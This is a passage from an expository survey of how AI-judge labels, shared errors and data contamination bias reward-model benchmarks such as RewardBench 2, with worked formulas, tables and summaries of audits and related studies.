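Circularity is the worry that a benchmark with AI labels rewards models for resembling the labelers. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, which allows a partial test. The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs with GPT-4o's preferences. The Skywork data has 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. The table shows the best reward model for each base model and dataset, with the Tulu score first and the Skywork score second:

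| Base model | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 / 62.9 | 71.3 / 93.7 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.6 / 63.2 | 72.3 / 89.3 | 81.3 / 90.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.4 / 60.2 | 72.5 / 86.3 | 81.8 / 89.3 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 / 60.6 | 76.0 / 83.4 | 78.4 / 83.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 / 62.5 | 76.2 / 92.3 | 86.7 / 92.0 |

Training on GPT-4o's preferences raises Factuality scores by 8.5 to 12.9 points for every base model. It lowers scores on Focus, where the labels come from altered prompts rather than AI judges. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because a reward model that learned GPT-4o's mistakes would be scored as correct wherever the labels contain the same mistakes.

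Real differences in skill could produce the same table. The Tulu data is more than three times as large and may simply teach more about factual accuracy. The Skywork team selected its data to produce high scores on existing benchmarks, and Focus imitates a subset of the first RewardBench, so its lead there has an explanation of its own. Safety also counts against circularity. GPT-4o labeled those responses too, yet the reward models trained on its preferences did worse there every time. (People checked half of the Safety items, and it is easier to see whether a response refuses than whether a date is right, so there may have been few shared mistakes to reward.)

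The size of the gap is more informative than its direction. Suppose two reward models are equally accurate, and that raters who are both wrong always pick the same wrong response. If 5.2% of the labels are wrong and the models' shared-error rates differ by 0.3, the earlier formula for comparing two reward models gives a gap of 3 points. With the same difference in rates, 19% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce the whole 11.4-point gap on Tulu 8B SFT. Most of that gap is therefore probably due to skill, though a few points may come from shared errors.

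The leaderboard can be read in the same two ways. GPT-4.1 (82.9) and Claude Opus 4 (82.7) lead on Factuality, and they come from the two companies whose models supplied the labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest average over all six subsets but scores only 65.7 on Factuality. A program or a person checked every label on three other subsets: Ties, Precise Instruction Following and Math. Gemini is slightly behind GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on Ties (83.4 against 85.4 and 83.7), but clearly ahead of both on Precise Instruction Following (55.3 against 39.7 and 41.9) and Math (81.1 against 65.2 and 74.9). Still, shared errors could explain the full 17-point Factuality gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini only if at least 8.6% of the labels were wrong. At that minimum, GPT-4.1 would have to share every error and Gemini none.

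Stranger still, GPT-4o scores 56.8 on Factuality and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.3, although both had agreed with the label on every item that was kept. Medical researchers try to keep a test out of the reference used to evaluate it, because the overlap should inflate its score. The malaria study *When Diagnosis Meets Reality* used a composite reference that counted a sample as positive whenever a DNA test called nested PCR was positive, then scored nested PCR against that reference. Under this rule nested PCR can't have any false positives, so its specificity should be 100%, but the study reports 75%.

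GPT-4o shows no such advantage, even though the same version of the model was used for labeling and then tested. This is probably because the task changed. GPT-4o judged whether each response was accurate when labeling, but in the test it either picked the best of the four responses or rated each from 1 to 10, whichever gave the better result. Ratings often tie, and a tie earns only partial credit.

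This eases the concern about circularity. If GPT-4o doesn't reproduce its own verdicts, related models are unlikely to score well just by imitating it, and GPT-4.1 mini scores only 60.8. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 probably lead because they are better at spotting errors. But it also casts some doubt on the labels, because if GPT-4o's answers depend so much on how the question is asked, many of its verdicts were probably uncertain. New labels for the same 475 items, from people or from another company's model, would show how much of the lead is real.

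The choice of responses may also favor models related to the ones that wrote them. In a separate experiment with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. They gave this as a reason to draw responses from many models. The Factuality pool included responses from GPT-4o and an earlier Claude, so the judges assessed some text from their own model families.

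### The defense from downstream results

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, most of which check responses against known answers or by running generated code. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests, and Factuality was the subset with the highest correlation. Scores based on labels that were mostly noise or GPT-4o's quirks could hardly predict success at arithmetic and programming.

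This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but it is little help in detecting a bias of a few points. The 113 reward models differ so widely in quality that the correlation would barely change if one family of models gained three points.

The results for reinforcement learning are weaker, since RewardBench 2 could identify bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. The team took a language model with an average test score of 54.1 and trained it with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Nine of the reward models were built on the same line of models as the language model, had seen similar prompts in training, and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2. All nine produced language models that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Three bad reward models, with benchmark scores of 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, produced language models that scored 56.4,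 54.2 and 38.0 respectively.

The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models on the benchmark, at 72.9, was built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was also the best at picking among responses, but PPO training against it reached only 54.5, hardly better than no training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, split the items of RewardBench 2 into pairs and used them to test generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B agreed with 87.9% of the labels and RRM-32B with 88.5%. The team then trained the same language model against each. The language model kept improving on outside tests when trained against Qwen3-14B, but when it was trained against RRM-32B, its test results collapsed even as its reward rose.

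Lai and colleagues argue that label accuracy can mislead because a reward model can reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies to an upset user, but only because that reply has bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every label and then judge whether each reward model's reasons matched it. On RewardBench 2, the reasons didn't match in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Label accuracy had a correlation of 0.38 with the quality of the language model trained using the reward model. The correlation was 0.92 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons also matched.

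The second figure warrants caution. It rests on a handful of reward models, two of which the team trained to do well on this measure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the explanations and graded against them, and its own verdicts had the lowest mismatch rate, 1.7%. It was instructed to justify whatever label it received, so it would have defended wrong labels too. Human annotators mostly agreed with the 53 of its judgments they checked, but those came from a different dataset.

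The evidence against plain accuracy holds even without Gemini's explanations. When Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels alone, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. The language model trained against it averaged 57.6 on eight tests, compared with 58.1 for one trained against the original reward model. That difference is tiny, but a gain of 6.5 points on the benchmark should have led to some improvement in the language model.

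### How two newer benchmarks answer the charge

Liu and colleagues discuss circularity in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, whose labels come from Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini. They point out that neither model is among the 19 evaluators they test. GPT-4.1 is among them, however, and it helped score some of the reports at an early stage. It scores highest on pairs of reports but falls to 60.1% at finding the best of three, so any advantage was limited. The evaluators also include models related to the labelers, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash.

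Their better defense is human review, in which three annotators who had PhDs or were working toward them independently ranked the reports for each task. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped the items still in dispute. This is another agreement filter, but people act as the second judge, and they are less likely than another language model to share the first judge's mistakes.

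However, the annotators worked from the same written criteria as the AI judges, so a flaw in the criteria would affect both. One item is about reinforcement learning for small language models as opposed to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The criteria give the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The report labeled as better satisfies criteria worth 10 of 18 points, and the other satisfies criteria worth 6. Three AI evaluators all preferred the other report, which had more sources, more recent ones, and concrete results. Liu and colleagues count this as a mistake by the evaluators, but a careful reader might agree with the evaluators. The team examined 52 wrong judgments by hand and found that 63.5% were of this type, based on qualities that the criteria don't mention.

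Liu and colleagues also argue that conventional reward models, which output only a number, share no architecture or training data with the labelers and still rank consistently across the benchmark's subsets. This is their weakest argument, because the same labelers scored every subset, so a bias in the labels would also look consistent. The best of these reward models, the 70-billion-parameter one that Malik and colleagues released, was also trained on data that includes the 270,000 GPT-4o preferences, and another OpenAI model supplied some of the benchmark's labels.

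The legal benchmark by Franzone and colleagues relies less on the AI judge's own knowledge. They assembled each prompt's context from existing passages on criminal law, either including the passage that answers the question or leaving it out along with related passages. When the answer is left out, the better response is the one that declines to answer, so the judge only has to recognize a refusal, which takes no legal knowledge. For the other items, the judge could compare the responses with an expert's reference answer.

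They checked the labels with three more judges from other developers (Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 120B). The four judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was a refusal (kappa 0.998), but much less on whether it was faithful to the passages (kappa 0.379). They gave the same answer on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, but chance would have produced 74.7% agreement because most responses were faithful.

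When the team rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' annotations, 91.7% kept their direction, but this headline result mostly reflects refusals. In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, the label depends only on which response is a refusal, and 99.8% of those kept their direction. In the remaining 263, the label depends on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, and only about 164 (62%) kept their direction. Most of the others must have become ties, since only 15 pairs in the whole benchmark reversed. The labels are therefore much more robust for refusals than for the quality of legal answers. Franzone and colleagues say that agreement among AI judges can't replace validation by legal experts.

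Training a small language model, Ministral-8B, on a mixture of general pairs and legal pairs with the AI judge's labels raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 59.3% to 84.9%. Because the same judge labeled the training and test pairs, part of that gain could come from imitating the judge. Accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, where the correct answers come from the statute, not the judge. Before this training, the model had answered yes to nearly all of them. On 117 bar exam questions, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, which could easily be chance.

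## One AI judge grading 71 models: how shared errors distort scores

How much a second AI judge helps depends on how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. One of their datasets, from the Stanford leaderboard HELM, held 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. Another, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

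For each pair of models, the team counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict, and some agreed almost every time. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

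This rate is m in the formula for benchmarks with one correct response among four. When m is 0.6, a reward model's score is too high if the model shares more than 62.5% of the reference's errors. The threshold is 75% when m is one third.

### What predicts the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs agreed most often when both were wrong. The first row gives the fitted rate for two models of average accuracy from different companies (and, for Hugging Face, with different architectures). The other rows give the change in percentage points:

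| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Typical unrelated pair | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On HELM, how often two models share errors depends far more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. On Hugging Face, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few open models, a common origin matters more. So choosing a judge from another company may do little to avoid shared errors when the judge and the model it grades are both strong.

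Strong models may agree because they have picked up the same misconceptions, but there are less worrying explanations. The researchers note that one wrong option may be closer to the truth than the others. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and two models that both answer those correctly would count as sharing a mistake.

### One model's answers as the answer key

The team next replaced the answer key with the answers of a single model, the "judge". They used the most accurate model from each company in turn as the judge. Every other model's score was the share of questions where its answer matched the judge's.

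Each judge gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company, and scores that were too low to models more accurate than itself. Invented counts show how both can happen. Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions:

| Model being graded | Both right | Only the model right | Only the judge right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | True accuracy | Judged accuracy |
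|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 550 | 50 | 250 | 90 | 60 | 60% | 64% |
| Weaker, same company | 560 | 40 | 240 | 112 | 48 | 60% | 67.2% |
| Stronger, unrelated | 770 | 130 | 30 | 42 | 28 | 90% | 81.2% |

A model gains a point whenever it gives the judge's wrong answer and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The weaker unrelated model gains 90 and loses 50. The stronger one makes few mistakes, so it can gain only 42, but it loses 130 by being right where the judge is wrong. If errors were independent and wrong answers random, the weaker model would score about 51%, well below its true accuracy. Inflated scores for models like this one are therefore a sign of shared errors.

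The researchers also fitted the overall agreement rate for all pairs of models. A model's judged accuracy is its overall rate of agreement with the judge, so this regression gives the size of the family advantage. At equal accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement by 1.2 points on HELM and 5.3 points on Hugging Face, where sharing an architecture added another 6.0. The advantage on HELM is therefore small on average, and the noticeable cases are probably particular pairs of close relatives.

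### From answers to verdicts

These models answered questions rather than comparing responses, and the "judge" never read another model's answer. A reward model has to score the better of two finished responses higher, which may be easier or harder than producing the answer.

The 60% figure doesn't apply when judges compare pairs of responses, because two judges that are both wrong about a pair always pick the same response. The relevant measure for pairs is the shared-error rate, s. Kim and colleagues don't report it, but their fitted agreement rates allow a rough estimate. For two typical unrelated models on HELM, the rates imply that both are right on 59% of questions, both are wrong on 16%, and exactly one is right on 25%. Each model is then wrong on about 29% of all questions, but on 57% of those that the other gets wrong.

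That is twice the rate for independent errors. Much of the overlap presumably arises because some questions are hard for every model, but shared errors distort a score in the same way whatever their cause. If a reward model and a judge had these error rates on pairs, the reward model's score would be about 4 points too high, by the formula e(2s − 1). Independent errors would make it 12 points too low.

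A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what a reward model does. Twenty language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For a typical pair of models, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and it made no clear difference whether the two models came from the same company. This correlation probably overstates how much error the models share, because any mistake in a human rating appears in both models' deviations.

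### Judges that favor similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had judges read and grade the other models' answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise merely because two models are both accurate. Theirs is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. For questions with k options, expected agreement is

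p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on correct answers, and the second covers agreement on wrong ones if those are spread evenly. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Treating every answer as certain, the typical HELM pair above has a similarity of about 0.33.

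The team put 8,707 questions to 39 models in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

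All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, and it tended to be higher for smaller judges. Goel and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it worse. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers. Still, the result weakens the common defense that the judge is not among the models under test, because a judge can favor another model that makes similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues used this defense for the AI labels in their deep research benchmark.

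Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This matches the HELM regression. So although better judges will make fewer errors, a strong reward model may share a larger fraction of them.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge makes more mistakes on some parts of a benchmark than on others. For *No Free Labels* (2025, revised 2026), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the team found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. Six language models each answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect.

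AI judges then had to say which of two responses was correct. The team knew from the human marks whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself. Agreement with the human verdicts, as Cohen's kappa, was:

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
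| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Phi 4's verdicts were no better than chance on questions it couldn't answer. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer before judging, it judged less accurately on the questions it had got wrong, because it compared both responses with a wrong answer. A correct reference restored most of the lost accuracy. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked nearly as well as human-written ones.

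GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and current models would do better. But the judge's wrong labels will still be concentrated on the questions it can't answer, and a reward model built from a similar or weaker language model will probably do poorly on the same questions. Krumdick and colleagues also tested five reward models that had scored highly on the first RewardBench. Some picked the correct response no more often than simple measures of word overlap with a reference answer did.

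### A judge that re-solves the problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model this pattern mathematically in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They assume that a judge without a reference answer works out its own answer and accepts a response only if the two match. The judge therefore accepts a correct response with probability c, the chance that its own answer is correct. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong ones, it accepts a given wrong response with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

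Their measure of success is the chance that the judge scores a correct response above a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Applied to two responses to one question, this is the chance that the judge labels the pair correctly if it breaks ties at random:

label accuracy = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

If a judge solves 70% of questions that each have four possible answers, its labels are 80% accurate. Label accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, when the share of questions the judge solves (c) is 1/k, the rate it would get by guessing among k possible answers.

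Shared errors make the labels worse. Let ρ be the chance that the judge's own answer matches the wrong response it is grading. Label accuracy is then ½(1 + c − ρ). If every mistake by this judge matches the wrong response, ρ is 0.3 and label accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. Here the judge shares its errors with the language model that wrote the response. A reward model related to both could easily make the same mistake, so such pairs can raise both the error rate of the labels and the shared-error rate.

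Chen and colleagues tested the formula as an upper limit. Claude Sonnet graded answers by a smaller model, Claude Haiku. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 27% itself, and its measured success as a judge was 49%, against a limit of 54%. On factual questions, it solved 57%, and its measured success was 74%, against a limit of 78%. One of the five comparisons exceeded the limit. Haiku, judging answers on a graduate science test, reached 79% against a limit of 69%. The researchers suggest that seeing a worked answer helped Haiku solve the problem, or that easy questions raised its score. Their data for that test couldn't separate good judgments from easy questions.

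The samples were small, at 198 to 360 responses per task, and the theory covers only questions with a single answer. A judge can do better than the formula predicts when a response is easier to check than to produce, such as a text that must avoid the letter u. Where the formula applies, a published benchmark score is a poor estimate of c. Sonnet's accuracy on the science test was 84% if unfinished answers were left out and 63% if they counted as failures. Its accuracy was 55% on a similar but less widely circulated test.

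### How a reward model comes to share a judge's errors

When developers turn a language model into a reward model, some of its preferences remain. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The Gemma and Llama models already differed in this way before becoming reward models.

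The team also trained its own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed in the first third of training and then stopped closing. With roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. These prompts have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure shared errors, but it shows that two reward models can learn from the same labels and still keep different leanings. Those leanings are most likely to matter when two responses are close in quality. The earlier finding that reward models from one pretraining run pick the same summaries is consistent with this.

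Training on a judge's labels is a more direct route. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a related case in which one language model, the student, learns from another's output and the same model then judges it. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each wrote 30,000 responses, and the team trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set. Both models then compared the two students. The leakage score is how far a student's win rate with its own teacher lies above the average of its win rates with the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The team averaged this over both students:

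| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The student learned from the judge's verdicts on pairs | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to training a reward model, because the student learned only which of two responses the judge preferred. This result suggests that training on verdicts passes on less bias than training on full responses. But these students wrote responses, while a reward model is trained to reproduce the verdicts, so the effect on a reward model could be larger.

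The score also doesn't measure any bias that both judges share. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, leakage was close to zero, which could mean that neither favored its student or that both favored the same kinds of response. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove distinctive style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of what the students inherited was style.

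A model trained on another model's labels doesn't learn all of that model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. They looked at test items that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model still got 72% of these items right. A reward model trained on a judge's labels can therefore correct many of the judge's mistakes, and a benchmark labeled by the same judge would count those corrections as errors.

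Another source of shared errors is reward models' slight preference for text from their own base model, which Malik and colleagues found in the Llama, Qwen and Tulu families. Every reward model ranked the same responses from eight language models, so differences in response quality can't explain the preference. It also persisted when the team compared only reward models trained on the same data. If an AI judge has the same preference, both will tend to choose a wrong response from the favored model over a correct one from another model.

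Models from different families can also share errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines biases that reward models and AI judges share, such as a preference for longer and more heavily structured responses. In its tests, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also traces these biases to features that differ between chosen and rejected responses in the training data of widely used reward models. This could lead a judge and a reward model from rival companies to both prefer a long, well-formatted wrong answer.

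### What dependence does to a medical test

Medical statisticians, among them Thibodeau in 1981 and Walter and colleagues in 2012, have studied how dependent errors bias the comparison of a new test with one imperfect reference. The effect takes only a few steps to derive. Let q be the share of all patients on whom both tests are wrong, beyond the share that independent errors would produce. If the error rates stay the same, every extra patient on whom both are wrong is matched by an extra patient on whom both are right. Among sick and healthy patients alike, one of those two is positive on both tests and the other is negative on both. Therefore:

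- apparent sensitivity rises by q / (share of patients the reference calls positive)
- apparent specificity rises by q / (share of patients the reference calls negative)
- apparent accuracy rises by 2q

Positive dependence always makes the new test look better than it would with independent errors. Whether it looks better than it really is depends on the starting point, which is usually too low. In Foody's example, where the reference is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, the figures change as the new test shares more of those errors:

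| Reference errors that the new test shares | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent) | 50% | 79% | 74% |
| 40 | 61% | 82% | 78% |
| 60 | 72% | 84% | 82% |
| 80 | 83% | 87% | 86% |
| 100 | 94% | 89% | 90% |

The true sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 80%. When the new test shares 40 of the 100 errors, its specificity already looks too high while its sensitivity looks far too low. Sensitivity moves most because the reference labels only 180 items positive, so each extra agreement changes it more. The same would happen if a reward model that flags rare bad responses, such as unsafe ones, were scored against an AI judge's labels. For preference pairs in random order, half the labels go to each position, and sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all rise by 2q.

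The comparison alone isn't enough to determine q. For pairs, it gives only the rate of agreement, which depends on three unknowns: the reward model's accuracy, the judge's error rate and the share of errors they have in common. Latent class models use data from additional raters, but they still require an assumption about which raters make the same mistakes.

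## An audit of wrong labels in reward model benchmarks

If we knew which labels in a benchmark were wrong, we could count how many of them a reward model repeats. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels by running 114 models, six of them reward models, on seven published benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. Four of the benchmarks test reward models and AI judges (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Land helped Malik and colleagues build RewardBench 2, so part of the audit covers his own work.

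### How the method finds a suspicious label

If a label is right, strong models should agree with it more often than weak ones do. If it is wrong, strong models should agree with it less, because they are better at spotting the response that really is better. Land and Bikel test for this with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that grew out of exams for people. It fits a curve to each item, giving the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label:

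P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The curve starts near c for very weak models and approaches d, the ceiling, for very strong ones. The item's difficulty, b, sets where the change happens, and a sets how sharp it is. A hard item with a correct label has a high b, but its ceiling should still be close to 1.

A low ceiling is therefore a warning sign, but direct estimates of d turned out to be unreliable. One mislabeled item in RewardBench 2 got a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly odd. So the researchers fitted each curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, which makes the curve rise, and once with the ceiling fixed at 0, which makes it fall. The item's score is

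score = (log-likelihood with d = 0 − log-likelihood with d = 1) / (number of models)

The method flags an item if its score is positive, which means the falling curve fits better. It flags the RewardBench 2 item despite the ceiling of 0.73.

Another flagged item, from the first RewardBench, asks about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled as better is a list of 13 points, one of which is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, the reverse of the usual custom. The other answer is shorter and accurate. GPT-4 had supplied the label by giving the longer answer a higher score. The item scores 0.158, which sounds small but is an average over models. Across 114 models, it makes the observed verdicts more than 60 million times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one. (The real evidence is weaker, because this treats the models' verdicts as independent.)

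### How many labels look wrong

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could fit. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify each label as correct, wrong or a matter of taste, after reading other models' arguments on both sides. It judged 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items to be mislabeled, excluding matters of taste. It judged 81% of all 874 to be either mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so the method missed about two fifths of the items that GPT-5.4 put in those two categories.

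Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label is much simpler and works nearly as well. It gives 91.5% precision in the top 200, against 95% for the fitted curves. Most of the signal therefore comes from disagreement between the label and the strongest models.

The 874 flags are also not 874 separate mistakes. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of them, and it builds several items from each original pair by rewriting the responses in different styles, so one wrong label can appear many times. The flags in RewardBench 2 were spread like this:

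| Subset | Items in the audit | Flagged | Score above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 380 | 37 | 20 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 112 | 23 | 8 |
| Math | 149 | 13 | 7 |
| Safety | 337 | 24 | 6 |
| Focus | 407 | 42 | 22 |

Land and Bikel read every item with a score above 0.05, except those in one expert-written science test. They found that about half of the 20 Factuality items had wrong labels, or roughly 3% of the subset. That is well below the 8.6% needed for shared errors to explain GPT-4.1's whole lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reaching 8.6% would require nearly all 37 flagged items to have wrong labels. The audit therefore makes that explanation less likely, though it could have missed wrong labels that GPT-4.1 and other strong models all accept.

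### Where the errors came from

The most common cause of a wrong label was a labeling rule that measured something other than quality. RM-Bench's hard items pair a condensed version of the good answer with a long, formatted version of the flawed one, to test whether a reward model prefers style to substance. Sometimes the condensing removes too much. For a prompt that asks for a program to find the common elements of two arrays, the response labeled as better restates the task in a single sentence, while the one labeled as worse contains working code. The method flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat items.

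Other errors came from reused data. The correct answer to a calculus problem about prey dropped by a hawk is 209.1 meters. The MMLU-Pro benchmark turned the problem into a ten-option question, but its answer key listed 198.7, and JudgeBench copied that key. Neither response in the JudgeBench pair gives 209.1, so both are wrong.

Some items have no single best answer. One is a request for a creative slogan for an environmental group, and it includes two reasonable slogans. In 16 multiple-choice mathematics items, two of the options are the same answer written differently.

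### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

On the preference benchmarks, one reward model stood out. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had detected as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. These figures are estimates of s, the share of wrong labels that a reward model repeats. By the formula e(2s − 1), where e is the share of labels that are wrong, they shift scores on pairs by the following number of points:

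| Wrong labels (e) | Skywork model (s = 0.78) | Other reward models (s = 0.38) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +2.2 | −1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10% | +5.6 | −2.4 | 8.0 |
| 25% | +14.0 | −6.0 | 20.0 |

An error rate of 4% is close to the average over all seven benchmarks. The rate in the last row is closer to that of RM-Bench's hard chat items, if about four fifths of the labels flagged there are actually wrong.

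The 38% is probably too low for wrong labels in general. The method detects labels that strong models reject, and reward models are presumably more likely to accept the wrong labels it misses. If the method finds half of the wrong labels and the other reward models agree with 70% of the rest, their overall s would be 0.54. At a 4% error rate, their scores would then be 0.3 points too high instead of 1.0 too low.

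Wrong labels can't account for most of the Skywork model's lead, however. It scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 75.4% for the best earlier open reward model. With a 0.4 difference in s, about 22% of RM-Bench's labels would have to be wrong to produce a gap that size, but the method flagged between 6% and 7%. The rest of the lead could come from skill, but it could also come from the model having learned the benchmark's labels, which would raise its agreement with the correct labels as well as the wrong ones.

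Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The training data may have included benchmark items by accident (contamination), or the developers may have tuned their data and choice of models to do well on public benchmarks (over-optimization). The responses alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark items.

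### How Skywork made its training data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The team cleaned the pairs in two stages.

In the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs, people checked labels using search engines and AI models. AI judges labeled more pairs after seeing similar ones that people had labeled. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human-checked ones, and then looked for new pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong. They repeated this eight times.

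People took no part in the second stage. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs, then filtered the remaining millions of pairs using that model, AI judges, and the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs. When people examined a sample, they agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs the filter had kept.

To guard against contamination, the team removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the prompts and responses for shorter overlaps, and an AI model reviewed the new matches and found no real contamination. A search for matching words can still miss a paraphrased item. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* describes how an earlier Skywork dataset accidentally overlapped with RewardBench through one of the dataset's public sources. The team started from the corrected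 version of that dataset.

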